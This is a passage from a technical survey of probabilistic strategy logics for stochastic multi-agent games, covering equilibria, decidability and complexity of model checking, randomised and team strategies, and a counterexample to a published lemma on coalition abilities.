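A strategy is a *best response* if its user could not do better by switching to another while everyone else keeps theirs. If every agent plays a best response, the strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, the basic notion of stability in game theory. Aminof and colleagues write these definitions as PSL formulas for agents that earn rewards by achieving goals ψ₁, …, ψₖ. The next table gives the formulas in slightly simplified notation.

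| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cᵢⱼ | the reward agent i receives if the path satisfies ψⱼ |
| Eᵢ(β) = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ × Pβ(ψⱼ) | agent i's expected payoff under β |
| β[i→y] | the binding that gives agent i the strategy y and otherwise agrees with β |
| BRᵢ(β) = ∀y. Eᵢ(β[i→y]) ≤ Eᵢ(β) | agent i plays a best response, because no strategy y would raise its expected payoff |
| NE(β) = BR₁(β) ∧ … ∧ BRₙ(β) | all n agents play best responses |

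Adding a small number ε to the right side of the inequality gives an approximate version, in which no agent can gain more than ε by switching.

In a single round of the pursuit game where the pursuer earns 1 for a catch and the evader earns 1 for an escape, the only equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin. If the evader favoured one side, the pursuer would do best to always go there, and the evader would then gain by switching sides.

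Now suppose that the two players are friends who want to meet, so both earn 1 if their picks match. The game then has three equilibria: both always go left, both always go right, or both toss a fair coin. In the third, they meet only half of the time, yet neither can improve on this alone. PSL can single out the better equilibria with a formula for *social welfare*, the sum of all payoffs:

NE(β) ∧ ∀x′. (NE(β′) → Σᵢ Eᵢ(β′) ≤ Σᵢ Eᵢ(β)).

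The binding β′ assigns the strategies x′ to the agents. The formula is true if β is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher total payoff. The total is 2 if the friends always go to the same side and 1 if they toss coins.

Another formula describes a system, agent 1, that has to work among agents with goals of their own:

∃x₁.∀x₂…∀xₙ. ((BR₂(β) ∧ … ∧ BRₙ(β)) → Pβ(ψ) = 1).

The formula requires that agent 1 has a strategy that achieves ψ with probability 1 whenever all the others play best responses. This is weaker than the guarantee in PATL, which must hold against every behaviour of the others. The formula is also true if agent 1 has a strategy that leaves the others without an equilibrium, so a designer should check separately that an equilibrium exists.

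PSL expresses all these notions with the same few operators. An extension of rPATL by Kwiatkowska and colleagues has a special operator for one kind of equilibrium between two coalitions. This extension can also express rewards that accumulate along a path, while PSL can only express rewards that an agent gets for achieving a goal.

### Why a constant is not enough

The best-response formula compares two probabilities that both depend on the agents' strategies. A logic that compares probabilities only with constants cannot express this comparison directly, even if it keeps track of strategies.

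*Stochastic Game Logic* (Baier, Brázdil and colleagues, 2012) defines a logic, SGL, for turn-based games. Its formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Φ means that A has a strategy that makes Φ true. Unlike in ATL, this strategy stays in force while the subformulas of Φ are evaluated, until another operator replaces it for some of the agents. SGL can therefore express that agent C has a reply to whatever strategies A and B have chosen. The operator P⋈λ compares a probability with a fixed number λ, and automata describe the goals.

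In one example, a banker wants a strategy that earns at least 100,000 dollars within a year with probability 0.9. The banker also wants to be able to have 120,000 dollars available within a day if there is an emergency. The second requirement needs a nested ⟨⟨banker⟩⟩ because the banker may abandon the original plan in an emergency.

SGL can describe an equilibrium if the payoffs are known in advance. For two agents with goals ψ₁ and ψ₂, the formula

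⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(P≥r₁(ψ₁) ∧ P≥r₂(ψ₂) ∧ ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩P>r₁(ψ₁) ∧ ¬⟨⟨2⟩⟩P>r₂(ψ₂))

expresses that they have an equilibrium in which they succeed with probabilities r₁ and r₂. The first two parts give each agent at least this probability, and the last two rule out any gain from switching alone. But r₁ and r₂ must be specific rational numbers. To express that some equilibrium exists, this approach would need one such formula for every possible pair of probabilities, including irrational ones. PSL needs only one formula because it compares the agent's new payoff with its old one, whatever that is.

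### One strategy for every bound

PSL model checking is undecidable if strategies may use unlimited memory, even with a single agent. The difficulty comes from nested probabilities. In PSL, an inner probability can refer to the same strategy as an outer one, so a single strategy must meet all the bounds, after every history where they apply. A program cannot evaluate the inner formula first, because its truth depends on a strategy the program has not yet found. This order does work in PATL, where each nested ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ allows a new choice of strategy.

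Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2006), in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives*, give a small example of how much memory such a strategy may need. In their game, a single player repeatedly chooses between two moves:

- The first move goes right with probability 3/4 and otherwise stops the game.
- The second move goes right with probability 3/4 and left with probability 1/4, and never stops the game.

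After going left or right, the player is back in the same state and chooses again. The requirement, written in PSL, is

∃x. Pₓ(G(¬stop ∧ Pₓ(F stop) > 0)) > 0.

The player needs a single strategy that gives a positive chance of never stopping but always leaves stopping possible. One such strategy is to count the steps to the right minus the steps to the left, and to take the risky first move only when the count is zero or less. The count tends to grow, so the player returns to zero less and less often. From 1, the count returns to zero with probability 1/3. The probability h of stopping therefore satisfies h = 1/4 + 3/4 · 1/3 · h, which gives h = 1/3. The game goes on forever with probability 2/3, though returning to zero and stopping always remains possible.

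No strategy with finite memory can do this, because it would turn the game into a finite Markov chain. The requirement has the same form as the PCTL formula [G(¬a ∧ [F a]>0)]>0, which is true only in infinite chains. The corresponding PATL formula

⟨⟨player⟩⟩[G(¬stop ∧ ⟨⟨player⟩⟩[F stop]>0)]>0

is true for a much simpler reason. The player can always take the safe move, because the inner operator asks only whether it could switch to the risky one.

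To prove undecidability, Brázdil and colleagues use a strategy to write down the computation of a counter machine. The player represents a number I by picking a certain move I times in a row. Each repetition takes place only with probability 1/2, so the number affects the probabilities of later events. To compare two numbers I and J, they construct a game in which the player reaches a marked state with probability

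1/2 + 2^−(I+4) − 2^−(J+4).

This equals 1/2 exactly when I = J. Similar constructions check that a counter has gone up or down by one. The full formula requires every pair of successive configurations to pass these checks. The player has a winning strategy exactly when the machine has an infinite computation that executes its first instruction infinitely often, and no algorithm can decide whether such a computation exists. The problem is in fact highly undecidable, in the same sense as satisfiability for PCTL.

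The problem remains undecidable if the strategy must use finite memory but the size of that memory has no limit. A program can try all such strategies one after another and will find a winning one if it exists, but if none exists, the program runs forever.

The proof needs a bound strictly between 0 and 1, such as "exactly 1/2". Aminof and colleagues leave open whether PSL is decidable with unlimited memory if formulas can only compare probabilities with each other and with 0 and 1. Baier and colleagues leave the corresponding question open for SGL, although they cite a 2008 proof that it is decidable for one agent with a single fixed strategy.

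### From strategies to real numbers

PSL becomes decidable if all strategies are memoryless. A memoryless strategy is a finite list of probabilities, one for each state and action. Aminof and colleagues represent each probability by a real variable and translate the whole PSL formula into a sentence of *real arithmetic*. Such a sentence is a statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparisons, "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers "for some" and "for all". An algorithm can decide whether any given sentence of this kind is true.

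The pursuit game has only two states, so the translation is short. Take the formula

∃x.∀y. P⟨x,y⟩(F caught) ≥ 1.

In principle, each strategy has four variables, one for each action in each state. The players' actions in *caught* make no difference, and the two probabilities in *free* add up to 1, so one number is enough for each strategy. Let a be the probability that the pursuer goes left in *free*, and b the probability that the evader does.

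1. The quantifier ∃x becomes "for some a between 0 and 1", and ∀y becomes "for all b between 0 and 1".
2. The probability of a catch in the next round is c = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).
3. The probability v of an eventual catch satisfies v = c + (1 − c)·v, because the pursuer either succeeds now or gets another chance in the same state.
4. If c is 0, every number solves this equation, so the translation adds the condition that v is 0 if the goal is out of reach.

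The result is the sentence

∃a (0 ≤ a ≤ 1 ∧ ∀b (0 ≤ b ≤ 1 → ∃v (v = c + (1 − c)·v ∧ (c = 0 → v = 0) ∧ v ≥ 1))),

where c stands for the expression in step 2. The sentence is true. For a = 1/2, c is 1/2 whatever b is, so v must be 1. For a = 1, the choice b = 0 gives c = 0 and therefore v = 0, which is the case of an evader that always runs to the other side.

Equilibrium formulas work in the same way. If the pursuer switches from a to a′, the probability of a catch in the next round changes by (a′ − a)(2b − 1). The pursuer is playing a best response only if this change is not positive for any a′ between 0 and 1. If the evader switches from b to b′, the probability changes by (b′ − b)(2a − 1), which must not be negative for any b′. Only a = b = 1/2 meets both conditions.

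For a goal with several temporal operators, the program first turns the goal into a deterministic automaton, which reads the path state by state and tracks how much of the goal has been achieved. It then sets up equations like the one in step 3 for every combination of a game state and an automaton state. The transition probabilities in these equations are expressions in the strategy variables rather than numbers.

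If one probability occurs inside another, the truth of the inner formula in each state also depends on these variables. The translation therefore includes another variable for each state that is positive exactly when the inner formula is true there. Baier and colleagues had developed this kind of translation for SGL. Aminof and colleagues added the comparisons between terms and replaced SGL's automata with temporal formulas, which are easier to read.

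### How much the translation costs

Aminof and colleagues rely on an algorithm that decides a sentence of real arithmetic in space exponential in its number of quantifiers but only logarithmic in its length. The translation needs variables for every state of a deterministic automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the temporal formula. The number of quantifiers is therefore polynomial in the size of the system and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Deciding the sentence then takes space exponential in the size of the system and triply exponential in the length of the formula.

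The complexity is much lower for *vanilla PSL*, in which every temporal operator stands directly under a probability operator, as in Pβ(F p). Each goal and its automaton then have a fixed size. All the equilibrium formulas above belong to vanilla PSL if the agents' goals have this simple form.

| Logic | Strategies | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| PSL | unlimited memory | undecidable |
| PSL | memoryless | space exponential in the system and triple-exponential in the formula |
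| vanilla PSL | memoryless | space double-exponential in the nesting depth, and exponential in the formula and the system |
| vanilla PSL, fixed nesting depth | memoryless | in EXPSPACE |
| SGL | memoryless and deterministic | PSPACE-complete |
| SGL | memoryless | PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE |

The *nesting depth* is the number of probability operators nested inside one another. It is 1 for all the equilibrium formulas above if the goals contain no probabilities. Adding an "infinitely often" operator to vanilla PSL does not increase the complexity.

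The last entry in the table is Baier and colleagues' bound. Aminof and colleagues find that the same algorithm yields only 2EXPSPACE, one exponential higher. The difference probably comes from nested formulas. The construction copies the translation of each inner formula once for every state, so the number of copies multiplies with each level of nesting.

Aminof and colleagues also translate in the opposite direction, from real arithmetic to vanilla PSL with one memoryless agent and no nested probabilities. A probability lies between 0 and 1, while a real variable can have any value. They therefore represent a number r by two probabilities r₁ and r₂ below 1/2, chosen so that

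r = 1/r₁ − 1/r₂.

To represent r = 3, for example, the agent can move to one special state with probability 1/7, move to another with probability 1/4, and otherwise stay where it is. The difference between the reciprocals of these probabilities is 7 − 4 = 3. A quantifier over real numbers then becomes a quantifier over strategies. The published proof requires both probabilities to be positive in every inequality. Since some strategies never leave the starting state, this would make a true sentence such as "for all r, r ≤ r" false. Attaching the condition to the quantifiers instead fixes this.

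Model checking even this small part of PSL is therefore at least as hard as deciding real arithmetic. The exact complexity of real arithmetic is a long-standing open problem, and any faster algorithm for deciding it would also speed up PSL model checking.

Later papers disagree about the complexity of PSL model checking. Belardinelli and colleagues call it 3-EXPTIME-complete in their discussion of related work, but neither they nor the 2019 paper prove this. The 2019 paper's upper bound is triple-exponential space, and a program that uses that much space may need more than triple-exponential time. Its lower bound comes from real arithmetic, which is decidable in exponential space and so cannot show that PSL needs triple-exponential time. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2023) repeats the original bounds, 3EXPSPACE in the formula and EXPSPACE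 in the system. The exact complexity of PSL for memoryless agents therefore appears to be open.

### Deterministic and partially informed agents

The translation to real arithmetic extends easily to deterministic strategies. Aminof and colleagues add the condition that in every state one action has probability 1. In the pursuit game, a and b must then be 0 or 1, and none of the four combinations is an equilibrium because one of the players always gains by switching sides. The friends who want to meet still have two deterministic equilibria. A formula can mix variables for deterministic and randomised strategies, for example to express that an agent could gain from randomising when its opponents do not.

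For an agent that cannot tell states s and t apart, the translation adds the condition that the agent's strategy gives every action the same probability in s as in t. Both additions are conditions on variables already in the sentence, so the method remains the same. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2023) lists PSL among the logics for perfect information. That is correct for the basic definition, where every agent sees the exact state, but not for the extended version.

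### How much an observer can tell

Mu and colleagues' logic, oPSL (the "o" stands for opacity), includes imperfect information from the start and adds two operators for what an agent can find out. The formula ⊙ᵢψ is true if no path that satisfies ψ looks the same to agent i as one that does not, so the agent can always tell from its observations whether the path satisfies ψ.

The second operator forms the term Dβ,ᵢ(ψ), the probability that agent i can recognise that ψ is true, given that it is. In the example of the sender whose message another agent may copy, suppose the agents' strategies lead to a theft with probability 0.2, and to a theft that triggers a warning to the sender with probability 0.1. Without a warning, the sender can't distinguish a theft from no theft. The degree of observability is therefore 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

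The definition and the model-checking algorithm disagree when ψ has probability 0. Under the definition, the degree then involves division by zero, and every comparison that contains it should be false. The algorithm instead sets the degree to 1, which would make a formula such as Dβ,ᵢ(ψ) > 0.9 true.

With memoryless strategies, oPSL model checking takes space that is triple-exponential in the formula, as for PSL, but double-exponential in the system. The additional exponential comes from comparing a path with all the paths that look the same to the agent. This requires turning a nondeterministic automaton that depends on the system into a deterministic one, which can be exponentially larger.

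### Auctions

Mittelmann and colleagues use PSL to check *mechanisms*, rules that turn people's choices into a collective decision, such as those of an auction. They assume that each participant has a private *type*, which determines how much that participant values each outcome, and that everyone knows the probabilities of the types. A strategy may depend on the participant's own type, so each participant has one strategy variable per type.

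One example is an auction in which bidders can buy an item immediately at a fixed price or take a chance. If exactly one bidder chooses to buy, it gets the item at that price. If several do, they bid against each other. If nobody does, all bidders bid, and the winner is chosen at random from the h highest. The winner pays the next bid below those h, or a minimum price if that is higher.

Suppose h is 2, the fixed price is 7 and the minimum price is 4. Three bidders value the item at 10, 8 and 5, and all take a chance and bid these amounts. The first bidder wins with probability 1/2 and pays 5, so its expected payoff is (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5. If it bought the item immediately instead, its payoff would be 10 − 7 = 3. The strategies are therefore not an equilibrium, and the best-response formula is false for the first bidder.

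This calculation assumes that all types are known. Mittelmann and colleagues also define expected payoffs for participants who know only their own type, and for the situation before anyone knows their type. Both are averages over the unknown types, weighted by their probabilities. PSL can express them because its terms can multiply probabilities by constants and add the results. If the equilibrium formula uses the payoffs for participants who know only their own type, it expresses a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which no participant expects to gain by switching strategies.

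### Comparing separate plays

Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám (2025), in *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)*, extend the comparison of probabilities with HyperSt², a logic that considers several plays of a turn-based game at once and labels each proposition with the play it refers to. The plays can start in different states, and a formula can specify which plays share a strategy.

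Their first example describes a strategy for agent 1 that reaches a target t with at least as high a probability as any other, whatever agent 2 does. For a game with a single starting state, PSL can express the same property:

∃x.∀y.∀z. P⟨y,z⟩(F t) ≤ P⟨x,z⟩(F t).

Here agent 1 uses x or y, and agent 2 uses z in both cases. HyperSt² can also express a single probability about two plays, such as the probability that both reach the target at the same step.

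Model checking for HyperSt² is undecidable in general, but decidable if the memory of strategies has a fixed limit. For memoryless deterministic strategies, it is PSPACE-hard and in EXPTIME. If the number of plays a formula compares is also fixed, it is PSPACE-complete.

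## When randomising changes the answer

PATL, PAMC and PSL allow randomised strategies, while ATL allows only deterministic ones. This difference can change whether a formula is true, even if every agent sees the exact state and remembers the whole history. This effect depends mainly on whether the agents take turns or move at the same time.

### Taking turns

In a turn-based game with a goal of the form "eventually p", a coalition gains nothing from randomising. Suppose it has three moves, after which it can reach the goal with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. Choosing among them at random gives a weighted average of these probabilities, which is never above 0.7. The coalition also cannot surprise its opponents by randomising, because they see its move before they make their own.

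A coalition that chooses a best move in every state can still fail to reach its goal. Suppose it can either wait or go straight to the goal. After waiting, it can still reach the goal with probability 1, so the two moves look equally good, but if it always waits, it never arrives. It must therefore choose a best move that also brings it closer to the goal. In a finite turn-based game it can always do this based only on the current state, so it has an optimal strategy that is deterministic and memoryless. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this known result with the case of simultaneous moves.

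De Alfaro and colleagues show that if a turn-based game also involves no chance, every state has value 0 or 1 for such a goal. The coalition either can reach the goal for certain or cannot guarantee any positive probability of reaching it. For every r above 0, the PATL formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[F p]≥r is then equivalent to the ATL formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p.

When players move simultaneously, the coalition may need to randomise. In the pursuit game, a deterministic pursuer cannot guarantee any positive probability of a catch, even with perfect recall, while one that tosses a fair coin in every round succeeds with probability 1.

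In a game without chance, a coalition that can succeed with probability 1 but cannot guarantee success on every path must randomise. If both sides use deterministic strategies in such a game, only one path is possible, so a deterministic strategy that succeeds with probability 1 against every reply also succeeds on every path, as ATL requires.

### Why the opponents need no coin

Randomising protects an agent from opponents who know its strategy. The opponents of a coalition do not need this protection, because in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[ψ]≥r the coalition commits to a strategy first and the opponents reply to it. Suppose the pursuer goes left with probability 3/4. The probability that it catches the evader is then 3/4 if the evader goes left and 1/4 if the evader goes right. If the evader randomises, the probability of capture is a weighted average of these two values, so it is never below 1/4.

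The same is true over a whole run. An agent could toss all its coins before the game and write down which move it will make after each history, so a randomised strategy amounts to a random choice among deterministic strategies, as de Alfaro and colleagues point out. The probability of the goal under a randomised reply is an average over deterministic replies, and some deterministic reply is at least as good for the opponents as that average. If every deterministic reply leaves the probability at or above r, every randomised reply does too.

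This argument works for a single bound on a single probability, as in PATL and PAMC, but not for every PSL formula. Suppose the pursuer always goes left, and a formula requires that the probability of a catch in the next round is either 0 or 1. Every deterministic reply satisfies this condition, but an evader that tosses a coin violates it.

Whether the opponents need memory depends on the coalition's strategy. If that strategy is memoryless, the game becomes a Markov decision process in which only the opponents choose. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) note in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* that a memoryless deterministic strategy is enough for reaching or avoiding a target in such a process. But if the pursuer alternates between left and right, the evader has to keep track of the rounds. A memoryless evader that always goes to the same side survives for at most one round.

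### Hide-or-run

In the pursuit game, randomising lets the pursuer succeed with probability 1. In some games, a coalition can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes but never reach 1. The standard example is hide-or-run, which de Alfaro and colleagues adapted from earlier work. A runner hides behind a small hill and wants to get home, while a thrower waits with a single snowball. In each round, both choose their moves simultaneously.

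| Runner | Thrower | Result |
|---|---|---|
| hides | waits | they play another round |
| hides | throws | the runner gets home, because the thrower has no snowball left |
| runs | waits | the runner gets home |
| runs | throws | the snowball hits the runner, who loses |

Suppose the runner runs with probability ε in every round. If the thrower throws in some round, the runner loses only by running in that same round, which has probability ε. If the thrower never throws, the runner will eventually run and get home. So the runner gets home with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the thrower does.

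Kiefer and colleagues calculate the exact probability v for a thrower that throws with probability x in every round. The runner gets home at once if exactly one of the two acts, and has another chance if neither does:

v = ε(1 − x) + (1 − ε)x + (1 − ε)(1 − x)v.

The solution is v = 1 − εx/(ε + x(1 − ε)). For ε = 0.1, the probability is about 0.95 if x is 0.1, about 0.91 if x is 0.5, and 0.9 if x is 1. The thrower's best reply is the deterministic strategy of throwing at once.

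No strategy gets the runner home with probability 1. If the runner always hides, the thrower can wait forever. Otherwise there is a first round in which the runner runs with positive probability, and the thrower can wait until that round to throw. The runner can lower this risk by choosing a smaller ε, but may then have to hide for longer. If the thrower only waits, the runner hides for 1/ε rounds on average, so a guarantee of 0.99 can take about 100 rounds.

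The two games therefore differ at the threshold 1, although both have value 1.

| Formula in the starting state | Pursuit game | Hide-or-run |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F goal (ATL) | false | false |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[F goal]≥1 | true | false |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[F goal]>1−ε, for any ε above 0 | true | true |

The runner can satisfy the last formula by running with probability ε/2 or less in every round, which guarantees a probability of at least 1 − ε/2. Value iteration gets the second row wrong for the pursuit game because it stops just below 1. Even the exact value would not settle this row, since it is 1 for both games.

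Hide-or-run also shows how slowly value iteration can converge. With a deadline of k rounds, the runner can choose with equal probability among k + 1 plans, which are to run in a particular round or not to run at all. Whatever the thrower does, it defeats only one of these plans, so the runner gets home in time with probability k/(k + 1). The thrower can hold the runner to this probability by choosing its own round in the same way. The program therefore computes 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. If it is set to stop once the value changes by less than 10⁻⁶, it stops after 1,000 rounds at about 0.999, with an error about a thousand times the tolerance.

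Reading a strategy off the values causes a similar problem. Because the hiding state has value 1, hiding leads to a state of value 1 whether the thrower waits or throws, while running risks a loss. Hiding is therefore the best move in the matrix game for that state, but a runner that always hides may never get home. In a turn-based game, some best move always makes progress, whereas here the only move that makes progress against a waiting thrower is running, which is risky.

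Goals of the form "always p" do not have this problem. Kiefer and colleagues prove that a player with finitely many moves in each state has an optimal memoryless strategy for avoiding a bad state, because the player only needs to keep the value from falling. For "eventually p", an optimal strategy may not exist, but if one exists in a finite game, so does an optimal memoryless one. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux first proved this result.

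### Deciding "probability 1" without the value

A program can settle the threshold ≥1 without computing any values. The algorithm of de Alfaro and colleagues alternates between finding traps and forbidding moves. In hide-or-run it works as follows:

1. It looks for states, other than the goal, where the thrower has a way to trap the runner for good. At first, the only such state is the one after a hit.
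2. It forbids every move of the runner that could lead to a trap. This rules out running.
3. It looks for traps again. Since the runner may now only hide, the thrower can trap it behind the hill by waiting.

Only *home* remains, so the runner cannot get home with probability 1 from behind the hill. In the pursuit game, the first step finds no trap because the pursuer can counter each of the evader's moves. The algorithm therefore rules nothing out and correctly returns that the pursuer can succeed with probability 1. It takes time quadratic in the size of the game, and its result depends only on whether each transition probability is 0, 1 or in between.

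The PAMC formula with two nested fixed points gives the wrong answer for hide-or-run, for the same reason as in the climber example. The algorithm avoids this error by forbidding risky moves before it checks whether the runner can still make progress.

The thrower can keep the runner's probability of getting home below 1, even though the value is 1. Before the game, it randomly picks when to throw: round n with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, or never with probability 1/2. A runner that runs in round n loses with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and one that never runs stays behind the hill forever with probability 1/2. The runner can always improve its chances by running later, so it has no best reply. The formula ⟨⟨thrower⟩⟩[F home]<1 is therefore true.

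De Alfaro and colleagues show that the thrower needs both randomness and unlimited memory for this. While the runner hides, a thrower with finite memory eventually repeats the same cycle of throwing probabilities. If any probability in the cycle is positive, then with probability 1 the thrower will throw at some point, so the runner only has to keep hiding. If they are all zero, the runner can safely run once the cycle has begun.

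For turn-based games, Chen and colleagues use the rule that a coalition can ensure "at least r" exactly when the other agents cannot ensure "less than r". In hide-or-run, the rule holds for r = 1 only because the thrower has unlimited memory. If both players had finite memory, neither could ensure its side of the threshold.

### One coin or two

When a coalition has several members, it matters whether they can randomise together. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 each pick left or right at the same time. Agents 1 and 2 win if they pick the same side and agent 3 picks the other.

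First, suppose agents 1 and 2 toss separate coins and go left with probabilities p and q. Agent 3 gains nothing from randomising, so only two replies matter. If agent 3 goes right, the coalition wins with probability pq, and if agent 3 goes left, it wins with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. Two fair coins achieve 1/4 against both replies, so 1/4 is the highest winning probability the coalition can guarantee with separate coins.

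Now suppose the two agents share a fair coin that agent 3 cannot see. Both go left on heads and right on tails, so they always pick the same side, and agent 3 picks the other side with probability 1/2. The two agents cannot guarantee more than 1/2, because the probabilities that both go left and that both go right add up to at most 1, so at least one of these probabilities is at most 1/2.

| How agents 1 and 2 may choose | Probability of winning they can guarantee |
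|---|---|
| without any coin | 0 |
| with one shared coin that agent 3 can see | 0 |
| with a separate coin each | 1/4 |
| with one shared coin that agent 3 cannot see | 1/2 |

Perfect recall does not replace the secret coin. The agents could base their choices on earlier random events, but under perfect information agent 3 has seen those events too.

The difference matters less if the agents can try again after every failure. With separate fair coins, they win each round with probability 1/4, so they eventually win with probability 1, but it takes four rounds on average instead of two. The difference matters when a failure is final, or when a formula bounds the probability of a single step, as in PAMC.

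Game theorists call the best separate strategies *team-maxmin strategies*. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studies them for a team that faces a single adversary. The members may agree on their strategies beforehand but cannot coordinate their random choices during play. *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016) recommends this model for security problems in which several resources serve the same goal but cannot communicate.

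Von Stengel and Koller proved that for any team-maxmin strategy, the adversary has a strategy that forms a Nash equilibrium with it. In the example, all three agents toss fair coins at the equilibrium. Neither agent 1 nor agent 2 can improve on 1/4 by switching alone. But if both switched to "always left" together, they would win with probability 1/2 against agent 3's coin.

The example also has worse equilibria. If all three agents always go left, the team never wins, and neither agent 1 nor agent 2 can change this alone. A program that finds an equilibrium may therefore not have found the team's best guarantee. Even finding an arbitrary equilibrium exactly can be difficult. In *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals describe this problem as complete for CLS, a class of search problems that always have a solution.

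### How much separate coins can cost

The loss grows with the size of the team. Suppose k agents win if they all pick the same side and their opponent picks the other. With a shared coin, they can still guarantee a 1/2 probability of winning, but with separate coins they can guarantee only 1/2ᵏ, which is 1/8 for three agents and 1/1,024 for ten.

No game in which each member has two moves can have a larger ratio between the two guarantees. *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2017) proves this by showing how to replace any shared strategy with separate ones under which every joint move keeps at least 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ of its probability. The team therefore keeps at least 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ of its chance of winning, whatever the opponents do.

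Schulman and Vazirani replace the shared strategy of a two-member team with independent ones by increasing each member's probability p of its less likely move to √(p/2). Suppose two agents share a strategy in which both go left with probability 0.02 and both go right otherwise. Under their method, each agent goes left independently with probability 0.1, so both go left with probability 0.01, half of the original 0.02. Both go right with probability 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, which is well over half of the original 0.98. If each agent instead kept its overall probability of 0.02 of going left, both would go left with probability only 0.0004, a fiftieth of the original.

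With separate coins, there is again a gap between what a coalition can ensure and what its opponents can prevent. In the three-agent example, agents 1 and 2 can guarantee only 1/4 with separate coins, but agent 3 cannot hold them below 1/2, because they can both go to a side that it chooses with probability at most 1/2. So ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩[X win]≥0.4 and ⟨⟨3⟩⟩[X win]<0.4 are both false. Even though everyone may randomise, it matters again whether the coalition or its opponent commits to a strategy first.

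### A counterexample to PAMC's Lemma 4

PAMC's definition multiplies the members' separate probabilities, while its algorithm solves a matrix game with a row for every joint move of the coalition. Lemma 4 in the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues is meant to connect the two by stating that ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[X φ]≥r is true in a state exactly when the value of the matrix game is at least r.

For the three-agent example, the matrix contains the probability that agents 1 and 2 win.

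| | Agent 3 goes left | Agent 3 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| both go left | 0 | 1 |
| 1 goes left, 2 goes right | 0 | 0 |
| 1 goes right, 2 goes left | 0 | 0 |
| both go right | 1 | 0 |

The value of this matrix game is 1/2, and the best strategy uses the first and last rows with probability 1/2 each. Lemma 4 therefore implies that ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩[X win]≥0.5 is true. The formula is false under the definition, because players 1 and 2 can guarantee at most 1/4 when they randomise independently. Lemma 4 is therefore false, and the algorithm gives the wrong answer in this game for every threshold ≥r with 1/4 < r ≤ 1/2.

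One direction of the lemma is correct. Separate strategies are a special case of a distribution over joint moves, so if the coalition can meet the threshold under the definition, the matrix game has a high enough value. The proof of the converse fails because Zhang and colleagues take an optimal distribution over the rows and assume that the members can produce it with separate strategies. In the example, the optimal distribution gives the two middle rows probability 0, so each agent must go left whenever the other does. Both agents sometimes go left, so if they randomise independently, both must always go left. The last row then has probability 0 instead of 1/2.

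The algorithm can therefore overestimate a coalition's ability but never underestimate it. Negation reverses the error. For example, ¬⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩[X win]≥0.4 is true under the definition, but the algorithm returns false.

Several important cases are not affected:

- A coalition with one member needs only one coin. The robot case study for PAMC belongs here, because its formula concerns robot 1 alone.
- For the threshold ≥1, every joint move that the shared strategy may produce must succeed for certain, so the members can simply agree on one of them.
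- For the threshold >0, each member can choose among all its moves at random. This gives every joint move a positive probability, including one that can succeed against the opponents' reply.

One way to repair the lemma is to change the definition so that coalition members share a secret coin, which makes the algorithm and its complexity bounds correct. The other is to keep the definition and change the algorithm, but then a single step is no longer an ordinary matrix game.

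With separate coins, the value of a single step can be irrational. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 win only half of the time if they meet on the right while agent 3 goes left. Their best strategy is for each to go left with probability p, where p² = (1 − p)²/2. Then p = √2 − 1, and they win with probability at least 3 − 2√2, or about 0.172. With a shared coin, their best strategy is to go left together with probability 1/3 and right together otherwise, which guarantees a winning probability of 1/3.

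A program can still decide whether separate strategies meet a threshold. It treats the members' probabilities as unknown real numbers, writes one polynomial inequality for each deterministic reply, and checks whether some values satisfy all the inequalities. This puts the one-step test in ∃ℝ. Zhang and colleagues' proof that PAMC model checking is in UP ∩ co-UP relies on solving each step in polynomial time, so it does not cover the logic as they define it.

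### What PRISM-games assumes

The logic rPATL avoids the mismatch because its definition already treats the coalition as one player. Chen and colleagues define the coalition operator through a two-player *coalition game*, in which one player controls all the coalition's states and the other controls the rest. Kwiatkowska's *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (2016) uses the same definition for the turn-based games that PRISM-games analyses. Merging the coalition's members is harmless in these games because no two members ever choose at the same time.

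For simultaneous moves, PRISM-games also treats the coalition as one player and solves a matrix game over its joint moves. In the three-agent example, it would therefore compute 1/2. This value is correct if the agents share a secret source of randomness, such as a list of random numbers that two robots store before they set out. If each robot draws its own random numbers during the mission, the correct guarantee is 1/4.

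## When agents cannot see or remember everything

So far, every agent has seen the exact state. In that case, the same ATL formulas are true whether or not agents have memory. If agents see only part of the state, memory and randomising can both change what they can achieve, even in a deterministic game with a single agent.

Suppose an agent must press key a and then key b to open a door. The keypad displays nothing, so the agent cannot distinguish q₁, the state before the first key press, from q₂, the state after it. Pressing a wrong key locks the door permanently.

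| State | The agent presses a | The agent presses b |
|---|---|---|
| q₁ | q₂ | locked |
| q₂ | locked | open |

A deterministic memoryless agent must press the same key in both states, so it never opens the door. A memoryless agent that presses a with probability p each time succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. With one bit of memory, an agent can record whether it has already pressed a key and so succeed with probability 1.

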